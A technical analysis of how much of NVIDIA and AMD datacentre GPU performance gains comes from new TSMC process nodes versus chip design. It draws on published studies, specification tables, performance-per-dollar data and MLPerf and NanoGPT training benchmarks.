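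Dally's estimate of the process share is probably too low, because the gain he assigns to complex instructions also depended on having more transistors. The H100 has 11.3 times as many transistors as the K20X, 7.6 times from density and 1.5 times from the larger die. This is close to the factor of 12.5 that he assigns to complex instructions. A Tensor Core instruction can do hundreds of multiplications at once only if the chip contains hundreds of multipliers, and those take up transistors. The H100's Tensor Cores could not have been built with the K20X's 7.1 billion transistors, but a chip with 80 billion transistors and the K20X's instructions would have wasted most of its energy on fetching and decoding. The gain required both the node and the design, as with the 8-bit chip and the 8-bit recipe in the earlier example, so the process share depends on which one we count first.

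The B200 gives a similar result, although NVIDIA publishes only its transistor count, 208 billion, and not its die area. Dally describes it as two dies at the reticle limit, about 858 square millimetres each. That implies at least 121 million transistors per square millimetre, which is 9.4 times the K20X's density and about 26% of the 5,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

### Trends across 102 GPUs

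The result of comparing two chips depends heavily on which two we choose. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead collected the specifications of 102 datacentre GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025. For each property, they fitted a straight line to its logarithm over time, which gives a constant yearly growth rate. They did this for all the GPUs, then for only the best-performing GPU of each year. Throughput here means peak throughput for dense matrices.

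| Property | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time, all GPUs | Growth per year, best GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughput | 62% | 1.43 years | 69% |
| 32-bit throughput | 51% | 1.67 years | 58% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 30% |
| Price at release | 15% | 5.03 years | 23% |
| Power | 5% | 15 years | 9% |

The best GPUs matter more for frontier training than the average GPU, and their price and power have grown considerably faster. Across all GPUs, the year of release explains only 16% of the variation in power, since most cards draw between 200 and 300 watts and a standard card slot limits them to about 300. The best GPU of 2007 drew 171 watts, and the best of 2025 draws 1,100. Prices are less certain than the technical figures because large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their price analysis.

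These trends are much slower than Huang's law, which IEEE Spectrum named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a 2024 presentation, Huang showed a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 to the B200's 20,000 trillion. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this is growth of 138% per year. The B200 figure assumes sparse matrices and, as mentioned earlier, uses 4-bit numbers, while the 2016 figure uses 16-bit numbers.

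Dividing out a factor of 4 for the shorter numbers and 2 for sparsity leaves a gain of about 130 times, or 84% per year, which is still well above 62%. The starting date probably explains much of the remaining difference. Huang's series begins with the last generation before Tensor Cores, so it includes all of their benefit and spreads it over only eight years.

Huang had earlier claimed a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.08 years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared this claim with data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that their 32-bit throughput doubled every 2.31 years. That is slower than Del Sozzo and colleagues' 1.67 years, but Epoch AI's data covers GPUs from three manufacturers and isn't restricted to datacentre models. For GPUs that researchers used in well-known machine-learning projects, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.00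 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit and 32-bit trends also include some design gain from coarser arithmetic, though far less than Huang's law does. The 16-bit trend uses 32-bit figures for the years before 2016. The 32-bit trend counts TF32, a format that NVIDIA introduced in 2020 and that keeps fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers.

They attribute the growth to 16-bit hardware, Tensor Cores, larger dies and the combination of several dies in one GPU. They call these short-term solutions and doubt that the trends will continue at the same rate. They don't estimate how much each cause contributed, or how much came from new nodes. Those estimates would require knowing the area of each component on each chip, which manufacturers rarely publish.

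Even so, one of their results shows how much design matters. On GPUs with plenty of 64-bit units, 64-bit throughput doubled only every 2.05 years, and on the others every 3.79 years. The short and long formats share the same dies and nodes, so a better process can't by itself explain why throughput grew so much faster in the short formats. NVIDIA gave more of the chip area to the short formats that AI uses. Its 2025 flagship, the B300, has so few 64-bit units that it falls into the slower group.

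### The opposite method

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, started from the transistors. They estimated how much faster a chip should be because of its physical properties alone, and credited design with whatever improvement was left. They call this remainder the *chip specialisation return*:

specialisation return = total gain / physical gain

The physical gain is estimated with a model built from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Its inputs are a chip's node, die area or transistor count, clock speed and power limit. The model first estimates how many transistors the chip has, then how many can work at once without exceeding the power limit, and finally how much work they can do. An 800 mm² chip with 5 nm transistors could in theory do about 1,000 times the work of a small 45 nm chip, but a limit of 800 watts reduces this to about 300 times.

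Bitcoin mining chips, for example, do nothing but compute one fixed mathematical function as often as possible. Their speed per square millimetre rose by a factor of 510 between the 130 nm and 16 nm generations. In the model, better transistors contribute a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 for everything else. On a log scale, transistors account for 92% of the gain.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the method to four kinds of chip:

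| Chips and task | Nodes | Total gain | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated video decoders | 180 to 28 nm | up to 64 | below 1 for the fastest chips |
| GPUs running games | 65 to 16 nm | 13–16 | 1.0–1.6 |
| Dedicated Bitcoin miners | 130 to 16 nm | 510 | 1.7 |
| Reprogrammable chips running the neural network AlexNet | 28 and 20 nm | about 24 | up to 6 |

A return below 1 means the newer chip uses its physical resources less effectively than the older one. The fastest video decoder, for instance, had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest, but its speedup was smaller than those extra transistors should have given. Among the GPUs, the first design on a new node usually had a lower return than its predecessor on the old node, and later designs on the new node made up the loss. Overall, the GPUs' return hardly changed from 65 nm to 16 nm.

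Neural networks were the exception because engineers were still finding better ways to arrange the calculations. Some of these arrangements improved the return up to sixfold on chips from just two process nodes. But the last improvements in the fastest designs came from using more of the chip, without increasing the return further.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute the difference to how mature each task was. Engineers had long worked on video decoding and game graphics, so few large improvements remained. Moving a task to a new kind of chip can bring a huge gain, but only once. Dedicated Bitcoin miners became about 600,000 times as fast, per square millimetre, as the ordinary processor in the comparison. Most of the gain from specialisation came with the switch to dedicated chips, and after that the miners improved mainly through better transistors. An article on the blog Computer Architecture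 Today adds that graphics benefits mainly from more processing units, which require more transistors.

### Why the two methods disagree

Fuchs and Wentzlaff would classify the same improvement differently from Dally. When a new chip does more multiplications at once, they count the gain as physical to the extent that the additional transistors can explain it, while Dally credits the Tensor Core instructions that use those transistors. Physical gain is also a broader category than process gain, because it includes gains from a larger die or a higher power limit even if the node stays the same.

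The two studies also measure different work. Dally uses peak throughput, which jumps whenever NVIDIA adds a shorter number format. Fuchs and Wentzlaff use speeds measured on actual tasks. Their GPU tasks are games, where shorter formats and matrix instructions had little effect at the time. Their GPU data also end with the 16 nm generation, just before Tensor Cores were introduced.

Applying a simple version of the Princeton method to Dally's own chips shows how much of the disagreement comes from classification. The H100 has 11.3 times as many transistors as the K20X and runs at 2.5 times the clock speed, so its physical gain is about 28. Dividing the total gain of 1,015 by 28 leaves a specialisation return of 36. On a log scale, physical improvements then account for 48% of the total gain, against the 13% that Dally gives to process. For dense 16-bit arithmetic, the return is 9 and the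 physical share is 60%. This version leaves out the power limit; including it would reduce the physical gain and increase the return.

Most of the apparent contradiction therefore disappears when both methods describe the same chips. The rest reflects a real difference between tasks. A return of 9, let alone 36, is far higher than anything in the table above, because AI computation tolerates low-precision numbers and consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which gave designers a larger opportunity than games or Bitcoin mining did.

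The design gain may not last, however. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the returns from specialising chips for neural networks to level off as the field matured, after which progress would depend on transistors again. They wrongly thought 5 nm would be the last node, but number formats support their general argument. NVIDIA has gone from 32-bit formats to 4-bit ones, and the number of bits can be halved only twice more.

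### From peak throughput to running time

Everything so far concerns how fast a chip can calculate. *Defying Moore* asks how much a finer node shortens the time a neural network actually takes, when the design stays the same. It divides the running time on the old chip into work limited by memory bandwidth, work limited by arithmetic, and work limited by delays. If these make up the fractions r₁, r₂ and r₃ of the time, and the new node speeds them up by s₁, s₂ and s₃, the overall speed-up follows from Amdahl's law:

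speed-up = 1 / (r₁/s₁ + r₂/s₂ + r₃/s₃)

The article assumes that a new node does not increase memory bandwidth, because chipmakers can attach the same HBM to an old chip, so the bandwidth speedup, s₁, is 1. For a move from 12 nm to 3 nm, it estimates that 6.7 times as many arithmetic units fit in the available area and run 2.165 times as fast, so the arithmetic speedup, s₂, is 14.5. In its example for language models, 26% of the time before the move depends on bandwidth, 64% on arithmetic and 10% on delays. The move makes the whole calculation only 2.9 times as fast, and bandwidth then takes up about three-quarters of the remaining time.

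| Move | Speed-up for language models |
|---|---|
| 12 nm to 7 nm | 2.0 |
| 12 nm to 5 nm | 2.6 |
| 12 nm to 3 nm | 2.9 |
| 7 nm to 3 nm | 1.45 |

The step from 5 nm to 3 nm gives a speed-up of only about 1.12 (2.9 / 2.6). The estimate of arithmetic speed hardly affects the overall result. If the extra units ran no faster than before, so that s₂ was 6.7, the move from 12 nm to 3 nm would still give a speed-up of about 2.5.

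The assumption about memory matters much more. The article's example follows BERT, a small language model from 2018, and arithmetic may take up a larger share of the time when training a frontier model. If speed depended on arithmetic alone, the article's estimates of area and switching speed imply a gain of up to 1.8 from 5 nm to 3 nm, as long as the chip could draw enough power. Designers would also normally give a new chip faster memory, but that would be a design gain.

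The article checked the formula by predicting how much faster NVIDIA's A100 would be than the older V100. The predicted speedup for BERT was 2.3 times and the measured speedup was 2.1 times. For a recommendation system, the figures were 1.8 and 1.2. This is a better test of the division of running time than of the process node's effect, because the prediction used the two chips' actual throughput and bandwidth.

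*Defying Moore* also presents Galileo, a 12 nm design that it claims could outperform both the 7 nm A100 and the 5 nm H100 on neural networks. If so, a better design can outweigh two generations of nodes. The evidence comes from models and simulation, though, and a simulated chip isn't affected by manufacturing defects or unfinished software.

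## Successive chip generations, with and without a new node

*Defying Moore* used a model to estimate the effect of a finer node. Comparing successive products is closer to a real experiment, although the design changed every time, so no comparison isolates the effect of the node. NVIDIA moved to a new node between the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022, launched the B200 of 2024 and the B300 of 2025 on nearly the same process as the H100, and moved again for Rubin in 2026. The step from the H100 to the B200 shows how much NVIDIA could gain with almost the same transistors.

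| | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | N7 | 4N | 4NP | 4NP | 3 nm class |
| Dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total die area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | over 1,600 | over 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Transistors (billions) | 54 | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 19.2–22 |
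| Dense 16-bit throughput (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 990 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |

*NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives the processes and die areas for the chips up to the B200. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* lists the transistor counts, power and bandwidth of the H100, B200 and B300. The A100 column describes the 80-gigabyte version, and the B200 column the version in NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB200 racks.

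NVIDIA's H100 datasheet and GB200 rack specifications give 16-bit speeds for sparse matrices, but its figure for Rubin is for dense ones. The table's throughput row therefore halves the H100 and GB200 figures to make them comparable. Without this correction, a GB200 rack would seem faster than a Rubin rack, at 360,000 trillion operations per second compared with 288,000 trillion.

The Rubin column is the least certain. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* doesn't name the process. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that it is TSMC's N3P, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports a 3 nm process and two dies of around 800 square millimetres each. The power range comes from an unofficial wiki page, AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*. NVIDIA has published two figures for memory bandwidth, 22 terabytes per second in its technical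 articles and 19.2 terabytes per second on its product page.

### Hopper to Blackwell

TSMC makes NVIDIA's H100 (Hopper generation) and B200 (Blackwell) on 4N and 4NP, two process versions made for NVIDIA. *Blackwell (microarchitecture)*, an encyclopedia article, describes 4NP as an enhancement of 4N that probably adds metal layers to TSMC's standard N4P. TSMC counts N4P as part of its 5 nm family and says it is 11% faster than the original N5. So the transistors may have improved slightly between the two chips, but NVIDIA didn't gain a full new node.

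Even so, the B200 does 2.53 times as many dense 16-bit operations per second. We can trace this gain through the chip. A GPU groups its arithmetic units into *streaming multiprocessors*, or SMs, and its peak throughput is:

SMs × multiply-and-add operations per SM per clock cycle × 2 × clock speed

The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Tirumala and Wong give 2,048 multiply-and-adds per cycle for a Hopper SM and 4,096 for a Blackwell SM. The H100's throughput implies 132 SMs at its clock speed of 1.83 GHz. Blackwell has up to 160 SMs, or 80 per die. If all are active, its throughput implies a clock speed of about 1.91 GHz.

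| | H100 | B200 | Ratio | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 75% |
| Multiply-and-adds per die per cycle | 270,000 | 328,000 | 1.21 | 21% |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 1.83 | 1.91 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Total | | | 2.53 | 100% |

Three-quarters of the gain therefore comes from the second die. The process accounts for at most the remaining quarter, and probably less, because NVIDIA also redesigned the SM. If some of the 160 SMs are switched off, the clock speed must be a little higher, but the two smaller factors still multiply to 1.26.

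Blackwell's second die mostly moves a factor of 2 in T = C / (N × P × U) from N, the number of chips, to P, the throughput of each, since a developer could always have bought two H100s. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that some NVIDIA boards from 2012 to 2015 already carried several dies, though a slow link on the board connected them. Blackwell's dies are connected by a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, about eleven times as much as an H100 can exchange with other GPUs. The faster link improves utilisation, because the two dies spend less time waiting for each other, but it doesn't raise peak throughput.

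Dividing throughput by the resources each chip uses removes the effect of size:

| Dense 16-bit throughput | B200 relative to H100 |
|---|---|
| Per chip | 2.53 |
| Per watt | 1.47 |
| Per square millimetre | 1.20–1.28 |
| Per transistor | 0.97 |

The figure per square millimetre is a range because the B200's exact area is uncertain. It lies between NVIDIA's "over 1,600" square millimetres and the reticle limit for two dies. Each Blackwell die has 30% more transistors than the H100 on roughly the same area, which is a large increase between two processes in the same family. A different mix of circuits may explain part of the increase, since memory, logic and off-chip connections differ greatly in density.

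The improvement per watt is larger, and the process may matter more to it. TSMC's technology page doesn't give a power saving for N4P, but for its other steps the percentage of power saved is up to twice the percentage of speed gained. An 11% gain in speed would then correspond to a power saving of around 20%, or 1.25 times as many operations per joule. That is somewhat more than half of the B200's improvement per watt on a log scale, and it is a generous estimate because it treats the H100's 4N as no better than plain N5. The rest would come from design, such as Tensor Cores that do more arithmetic for each instruction. This comparison uses maximum power, which is a limit for the whole chip and its memory, and training runs may draw less.

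These figures leave out shorter number formats. The H100 can use 8-bit floating-point numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, while the B200 can use 4-bit ones, at 10,000 trillion. A developer who could train entirely in each chip's shortest format would see a gain of 5.1 instead of 2.5, but none of the extra factor of 2 comes from the process node. Memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.4, nearly as much as 16-bit throughput. To reach peak 16-bit throughput, the B200 therefore has to do about 310 operations for each byte it fetches from memory, compared with about 295 for the H100. NVIDIA also doubled the bandwidth between GPUs and raised the number of GPUs it connects directly to one another from 8 to 72. Peak throughput doesn't include these changes, but large training runs benefit from them.

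The B300 isolates the effect of design even better, because it has the same process, number of dies and 208 billion transistors as the B200. NVIDIA raised dense 4-bit throughput by half, from 10,000 to 15,000 trillion operations per second. It also doubled the speed at which the chip calculates exponentials, which Transformers use constantly to compute how much weight to give each earlier word. NVIDIA seems to have made room for these changes by removing other circuits. A rack of B200s does 2,880 trillion 64-bit operations per second, while NVIDIA lists only 100 trillion for a rack of B300s, and 8-bit integer throughput fell by a factor of 30.

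A developer who trains in 16-bit or 8-bit floating point gets no more peak throughput from the B300, and its 16-bit throughput per watt of maximum power is 14% lower. NVIDIA presents its 4-bit format mainly as a way to run finished models, so the B300's advantage in training depends on whether developers can make 4-bit training work.

### Speed or power

To estimate what a full node change contributes, we need TSMC's own figures. The two middle columns below are alternatives.

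| Step | Speed gain at equal power | Power saving at equal speed | Logic density | Density of a mixed chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 15% | 30% | 1.84 times | 1.5–1.7 times |
| N5 to N3E | 18–20% | 32–34% | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| N3E to N3P | 5% | 5–10% | – | 1.04 times |
| 3 nm to N2 | 15% | 30% | – | over 1.15 times |
| N3E to N2P | 18% | 36% | 1.2 times | 1.15 times |

The N5 and N2 figures come from summaries of TSMC's research papers, and the N2P figures come from TSMC's technology page. For N3E, TSMC gives rounded figures of "approximately 20%" more speed and "over 30%" less power. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* reports 18% and 32%, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* reports 18% and 34%. The N3P figures also come from the Tom's Hardware article.

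TSMC's mixed chip is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. The memory and analogue parts shrink less than the logic, so N3E fits only 1.3 times as much of this mixture into a given area as N5. The range for N5 in the last column follows from an estimate by the design-software company Cadence that whole chips would shrink by 35–40%.

A chip can't get TSMC's full speed gain and full power saving at once, because the two figures describe the same transistor at two supply voltages, and a higher voltage makes it faster but uses more energy. Suppose a block of circuits on N5 does 100 units of work per second and draws 100 watts. Moved to N3E, it can do 118 units per second at 100 watts or 100 units per second at 66 watts. No voltage setting gives 118 units per second at 66 watts, so it is wrong to multiply the two gains and conclude that N3E does 1.8 times as much work per joule.

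Density determines how many circuits fit on the chip. We can multiply the density gain by the speed gain, but the additional circuits need power. On a mixed chip of fixed size, N3E allows 1.3 times as many circuits at 1.18 times the speed, or 1.53 times the work. Since each circuit draws as much power as before, the whole chip draws 1.3 times as much.

### What a new node can explain

This calculation gives a rough ceiling for the process gain in the two steps where NVIDIA changed node. From the A100 to the H100, 16-bit throughput rose by a factor of 3.17, with one die each time and almost no change in area. TSMC gives a speed gain of 1.15 for N5. NVIDIA increased transistors per square millimetre by a factor of 1.5, which serves as a low estimate of the density gain, and TSMC's figure of 1.84 for pure logic serves as a high estimate. The node could therefore explain a factor of 1.7 to 2.1,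 or 47–65% of the throughput gain on a log scale. Using the node's full gain would have required raising the chip's power by a factor of 1.5 to 1.84, and NVIDIA raised it by 1.75.

The gain from Blackwell to Rubin depends on the number format. Dense 16-bit throughput rose by a factor of 1.6, while 8-bit and 4-bit throughput rose by a factor of 3.5. According to NVIDIA's article on the architecture, Rubin has 224 SMs instead of 160, and its Tensor Cores do twice as much per clock cycle by taking in twice as much data along one dimension of the matrices. Together these changes account for a factor of 2.8, so the clock speed must have risen by about 25% to account for the rest of the 3.5-fold gain. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, a Korean commentary from valley.town, gives a matching increase from 1.90 to 2.38 GHz.

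| Source of the 8-bit gain | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Wider Tensor Cores | 2.00 | 55% |
| More SMs | 1.40 | 27% |
| Higher clock speed | 1.25 | 18% |

The wider Tensor Cores can't apply to 16-bit numbers in the same way, because more SMs and a higher clock speed alone would give a factor of 1.75, more than the 1.6 that NVIDIA lists.

If Rubin uses N3P, TSMC's figures for N3E and N3P together imply a speed 1.24 times that of N5. But 4NP is already faster than N5, and if it matches N4P, the speed gain over 4NP is only a factor of 1.12. Density rises by a factor of 1.35 for a mixed chip and 1.66 for pure logic. The node could therefore explain a factor between 1.5, the product of the two low figures, and 2.1, the product of the two high ones.

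| Step | Format | Total gain | Most the process could explain | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 16-bit | 3.2 | 1.7–2.1 | 47–65% |
| H100 to B200 | 16-bit | 2.5 | 1.26 | 25% |
| B200 to Rubin | 16-bit | 1.6 | 1.5–2.1 | 88–100% |
| B200 to Rubin | 8-bit or 4-bit | 3.5 | 1.5–2.1 | 33–58% |

These are upper limits because they assume that NVIDIA used every additional transistor for useful arithmetic and that the chip had all the power it needed. The gains from the process and the design also overlap. Rubin has 2.8 times as many 8-bit multipliers as Blackwell but only 1.6 times as many transistors, so the designers must have devoted a larger part of the chip to multipliers or made each one smaller. But on 4NP, they would have had far less room for the multipliers within the reticle limit.

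Even the increase in transistors doesn't come from density alone. NVIDIA counts two compute dies in both Blackwell and Rubin, but valley.town and AgentWiki report that Rubin moves its connections to other chips onto separate small dies. The total of 336 billion transistors may therefore cover more silicon. The change also leaves more space on the main dies for logic, which gains the most from a finer node. That could explain why the transistor count rose by a factor of 1.6 when the density of TSMC's mixed chip rises by a factor of only 1.35.

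NVIDIA projects that Rubin can train a model with 10 trillion parameters in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell needs, though nobody has confirmed this independently. That factor of 4 is larger than any increase in peak arithmetic, so NVIDIA must also be assuming better utilisation, perhaps because memory bandwidth more than doubled and the links between GPUs are twice as fast.

Rubin's gains look smaller per watt. With AgentWiki's range of power figures, its 16-bit throughput per watt is between 17% lower and 7% higher than the B200's, although the move from N5 to N3P should by itself cut power by at least 35%. Its 8-bit throughput per watt is 1.8 to 2.3 times the B200's. If the power figures are right, NVIDIA used the better transistors for higher clock speeds, faster memory and short number formats, and the energy needed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic hardly fell.

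AMD's Instinct chips show the same pattern. AMD moved the compute dies from a 5 nm process in the MI300X to a 3 nm process in the later MI355X, but kept an older process for the dies beneath them, which handle memory and communication. According to AMD's specifications, dense 16-bit throughput rose from about 1,300 to 2,500 trillion operations per second, and maximum power rose from 750 to 1,400 watts. Both increased by a factor of about 1.9, so 16-bit throughput per watt stayed almost the same.

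### When electricity is the limit

That bill matters most where a developer can't get more electricity. The throughput of a site is its power supply divided by the energy each operation takes:

operations per second = watts / joules per operation

This equation doesn't include the number of chips or their size. Suppose a site can give its GPUs 84 megawatts, enough to run 120,000 H100s or 70,000 B200s at full power. The H100s would do 119 million trillion 16-bit operations per second and the B200s 175 million trillion, or 1.47 times as many. The second die accounted for most of the B200's advantage per chip, but here it helps only if it reduces the energy used per operation.

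When a site's electricity supply is fixed, the improvement from TSMC's N3E is also worth more as lower power than as speed. If a developer takes it as speed, the site does about 18% more work. Taking it as lower power cuts the energy per operation by about a third, so the same supply supports about 50% more work. But the developer must buy about 50% more circuits to use that electricity, so a developer short of chips would prefer the speed.

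NVIDIA now designs sites around this trade-off. It plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of processors, networking and cooling. The plan depends on a control system called MaxLPS, which runs GPUs at more efficient settings and, according to NVIDIA, fits up to 40% more of them into the same power budget. NVIDIA rates the site at 160 million trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is the combined peak of all 40,000 GPUs. If the GPUs have to run below full power to fit, the site can't sustain that rate.

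NVIDIA also stores energy in the racks to smooth sudden jumps in power demand. It says this reduces the highest short-term peaks by about 20% compared with its earlier method, so an operator can keep less power capacity in reserve and install more GPUs. This raises a site's throughput without changing the process node or the chip's arithmetic.

### Performance per dollar

Most developers are also limited by money. Epoch AI calculated how much computing performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 through 2025. It multiplied the quarterly sales of 24 kinds of chip by their peak performance, divided by the total spending on them, and adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% per year (90% confidence interval: 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

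Performance per dollar rose by only 6% per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips made up about 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and nearly 80% a year later. In the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 version of the B200 offered 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and the GB300 version of the B300 offered 2.33 times. So the fastest growth in the series came from two chips that use the same family of processes as the H100.

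Epoch AI's measure multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so the measure excludes most of the gain from shorter formats. The B300 is an exception because its 4-bit throughput is three times its 8-bit throughput, instead of twice. Its lead over the B200 must come from this, since the two are equally fast in 8 and 16 bits. In those formats alone, the B300's score falls to about 1.55, below the B200's 1.76. The growth rate would therefore be lower than 49% for a developer who trains in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

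Performance per dollar also depends on how much of a technical gain the seller passes on to buyers. In early 2023 the H100 offered only 1.27 times the performance per dollar of the A100, although it was 3.17 times as fast and used a new node, so NVIDIA must have charged about 2.5 times as much for it. The B200 brought a much larger improvement in performance per dollar without a new node, but because these figures depend on pricing, they don't show that new nodes make chips worse value. The H100's own performance per dollar rose by a quarter between 2023 and 2025, as its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced the real price further.

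Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.38, compared with 1 for NVIDIA's H100, but the prices behind these scores aren't directly comparable. Google and Amazon design these chips for their own datacentres, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include its large profit margin. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the TPU and Trainium look better than they would at the prices an outside buyer would probably pay.

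The series also covers only the chips, at their peak speeds and on the date of sale. Developers must pay for servers, networks and electricity too, and may not start using the chips until months after buying them. The share of the chips' theoretical advantage achieved in a training run depends on utilisation, which can't be inferred from specifications and prices.

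## Timed training benchmarks

Two public benchmarks time real training runs, recording how long a machine needs to train a model to a fixed quality. MLPerf Training, from the industry consortium MLCommons, largely fixes the model but allows chips and systems software to change, so it mostly measures changes in P and U in the equation T = C / (N × P × U). The NanoGPT speedrun, an open online competition, fixes the machine but allows algorithms and systems software to change, so it mostly measures changes in C and U.

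### MLPerf: a fixed model on changing machines

An MLPerf task consists of a dataset, a reference model and a quality target, and the result is the time taken to reach the target. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that each submitter trains the model several times, drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. Results for language models still vary by roughly 5% either way. Submitters in the "Closed" division must use the reference model and, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, its optimiser, the method that adjusts the parameters. This rules out most algorithmic gains. Submitters may still choose a number format with fewer bits if the model reaches the target with it.

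MLCommons replaces tasks as the field moves on, which cuts many comparisons short. In 2025, for example, it retired a GPT-3 task in favour of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The oldest language task in the June 2026 round dates from 2024. It adapts an earlier Meta model, Llama 2 70B, to a collection of government reports. It uses *LoRA*, a method that leaves the model's 70 billion parameters alone and trains a small number of added ones. On eight chips, the times were:

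| Round | Chip | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (v4.0) | H100 | just over 28 |
| 2024 (v4.0) | H200 | 24.7 |
| 2025 (v5.0) | B200 | 11.2 |
| 2025 (v5.0) | GB200 | 11.0 |
| 2026 (v6.0) | GB200 | 7.86 |
| 2026 (v6.0) | GB300 | 5.61 |

NVIDIA published the 2024 times, and its *AI Training* lists the 2025 times with their official result numbers. The 2026 times come from Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight*.

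Between 2025 and 2026, the GB200's time fell from 11.0 minutes to 7.86, so later software made the same chip 1.40 times as fast. Within the 2026 round, the GB300 was 1.40 times as fast as the GB200. Together, these factors give a speedup of 1.96 times, and each accounts for half of the gain on a log scale. An analyst who compared only the best time of each round would have credited the whole speedup to the new chip. The same mistake is easy to make with headline figures such as the one from MLCommons (2025), which announced that the LoRA task had become 2.10 times faster in six months and compared this with Moore's law. That round included both new chips and new software.

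The even split is approximate, because different companies submitted the results and some tune their software better than others. The 7.86 minutes may also belong to the B200 rather than the GB200. What The Chip Happened's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, an investor newsletter, ranks an AMD chip that took 8.27 minutes behind the B200 but ahead of the GB200, which would be impossible if the GB200 had taken 7.86. If the 7.86 minutes is the B200's time, the starting point should be the B200's 11.2 minutes, which makes the software factor 1.43.

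The chip mattered more in training Llama 3.1 405B, which is closer to frontier work. In the 2025 round, 512 H100-generation chips took 269 minutes and 512 Blackwell chips took 121, according to NVIDIA, a factor of 2.2. In the same round, 8,192 H100s took 20.8 minutes. A year later, 8,192 GB200s took 7.07 minutes, 2.9 times as fast. If the newer chip's advantage is the same on 8,192 chips as on 512, software contributed the remaining factor of 1.3, and on a log scale the chip accounts for 74% of the speedup and software for 26%.

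### Timed gains and new nodes

The LoRA time fell by a factor of 5 from the H100 in 2024 to the GB300 in 2026. Based on the earlier comparison of specifications, the change in process node explains at most a factor of 1.26, or 14% of the speedup on a log scale.

The rest of the speedup came from software and chip design. IT-Online, which carries NVIDIA's account of the late-2024 round, reports a 26% gain on the LoRA task with the same number of H100-generation GPUs. If that gain carried over to eight Blackwell chips, software contributed a factor of 1.26 × 1.40, or about 1.8, over the two years (35% of the total speedup on a log scale), and the chips contributed a factor of about 2.8. Larger and faster memory explains a small part of the chips' gain. The H200, which is an H100 with that memory upgrade, finished 14% faster than the H100 in 2024.

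Comparing several changes of chip shows how loosely timed gains follow new nodes:

| Change of chip | New node | Task | Timed speed-up | Increase in 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | yes | small GPT-2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| H100 to GB200 | hardly | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| GB200 to GB300 | no | LoRA | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI300X to MI355X | yes | LoRA | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The first row comes from the speedrun's starting point, a program that trained a small copy of GPT-2. The speedrun's record history, copied by Ecosyste.ms, lists 90 minutes on eight A100s and 45 on eight H100s. The old program thus ran twice as fast on the new machine, well short of the full increase in peak throughput. Memory bandwidth had risen by a factor of only 1.7, so the chips may have spent part of their time waiting for data. Programs written for the H100 gained more. In 2023, NVIDIA reported MLPerf speed-ups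 over the A100 of up to 3.1 times, although that is a best case and includes the effect of later software.

In the last two rows, by contrast, the timed gains are larger than the increase in 16-bit peak, and number formats probably explain much of the difference. AMD began its LoRA run in 4-bit numbers and switched to 8-bit partway through. By What The Chip Happened's count, 64 of the 227 results in the 2026 round used 4-bit numbers in training. The previous section left open whether developers could make 4-bit training work. A run counts only if the model reaches the target, so they did make it work on these tasks. MLCommons (2026) notes that submitters used several 4-bit recipes, so the field hasn't settled on one.

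NVIDIA instead attributes the GB300's lead to its larger memory and higher power limit. With more memory, developers can divide a model among fewer chips, which then spend less time exchanging data. The lead was about the same on a much larger job. On 2,048 chips, the GB300 trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, 1.42 times as fast as the GB200.

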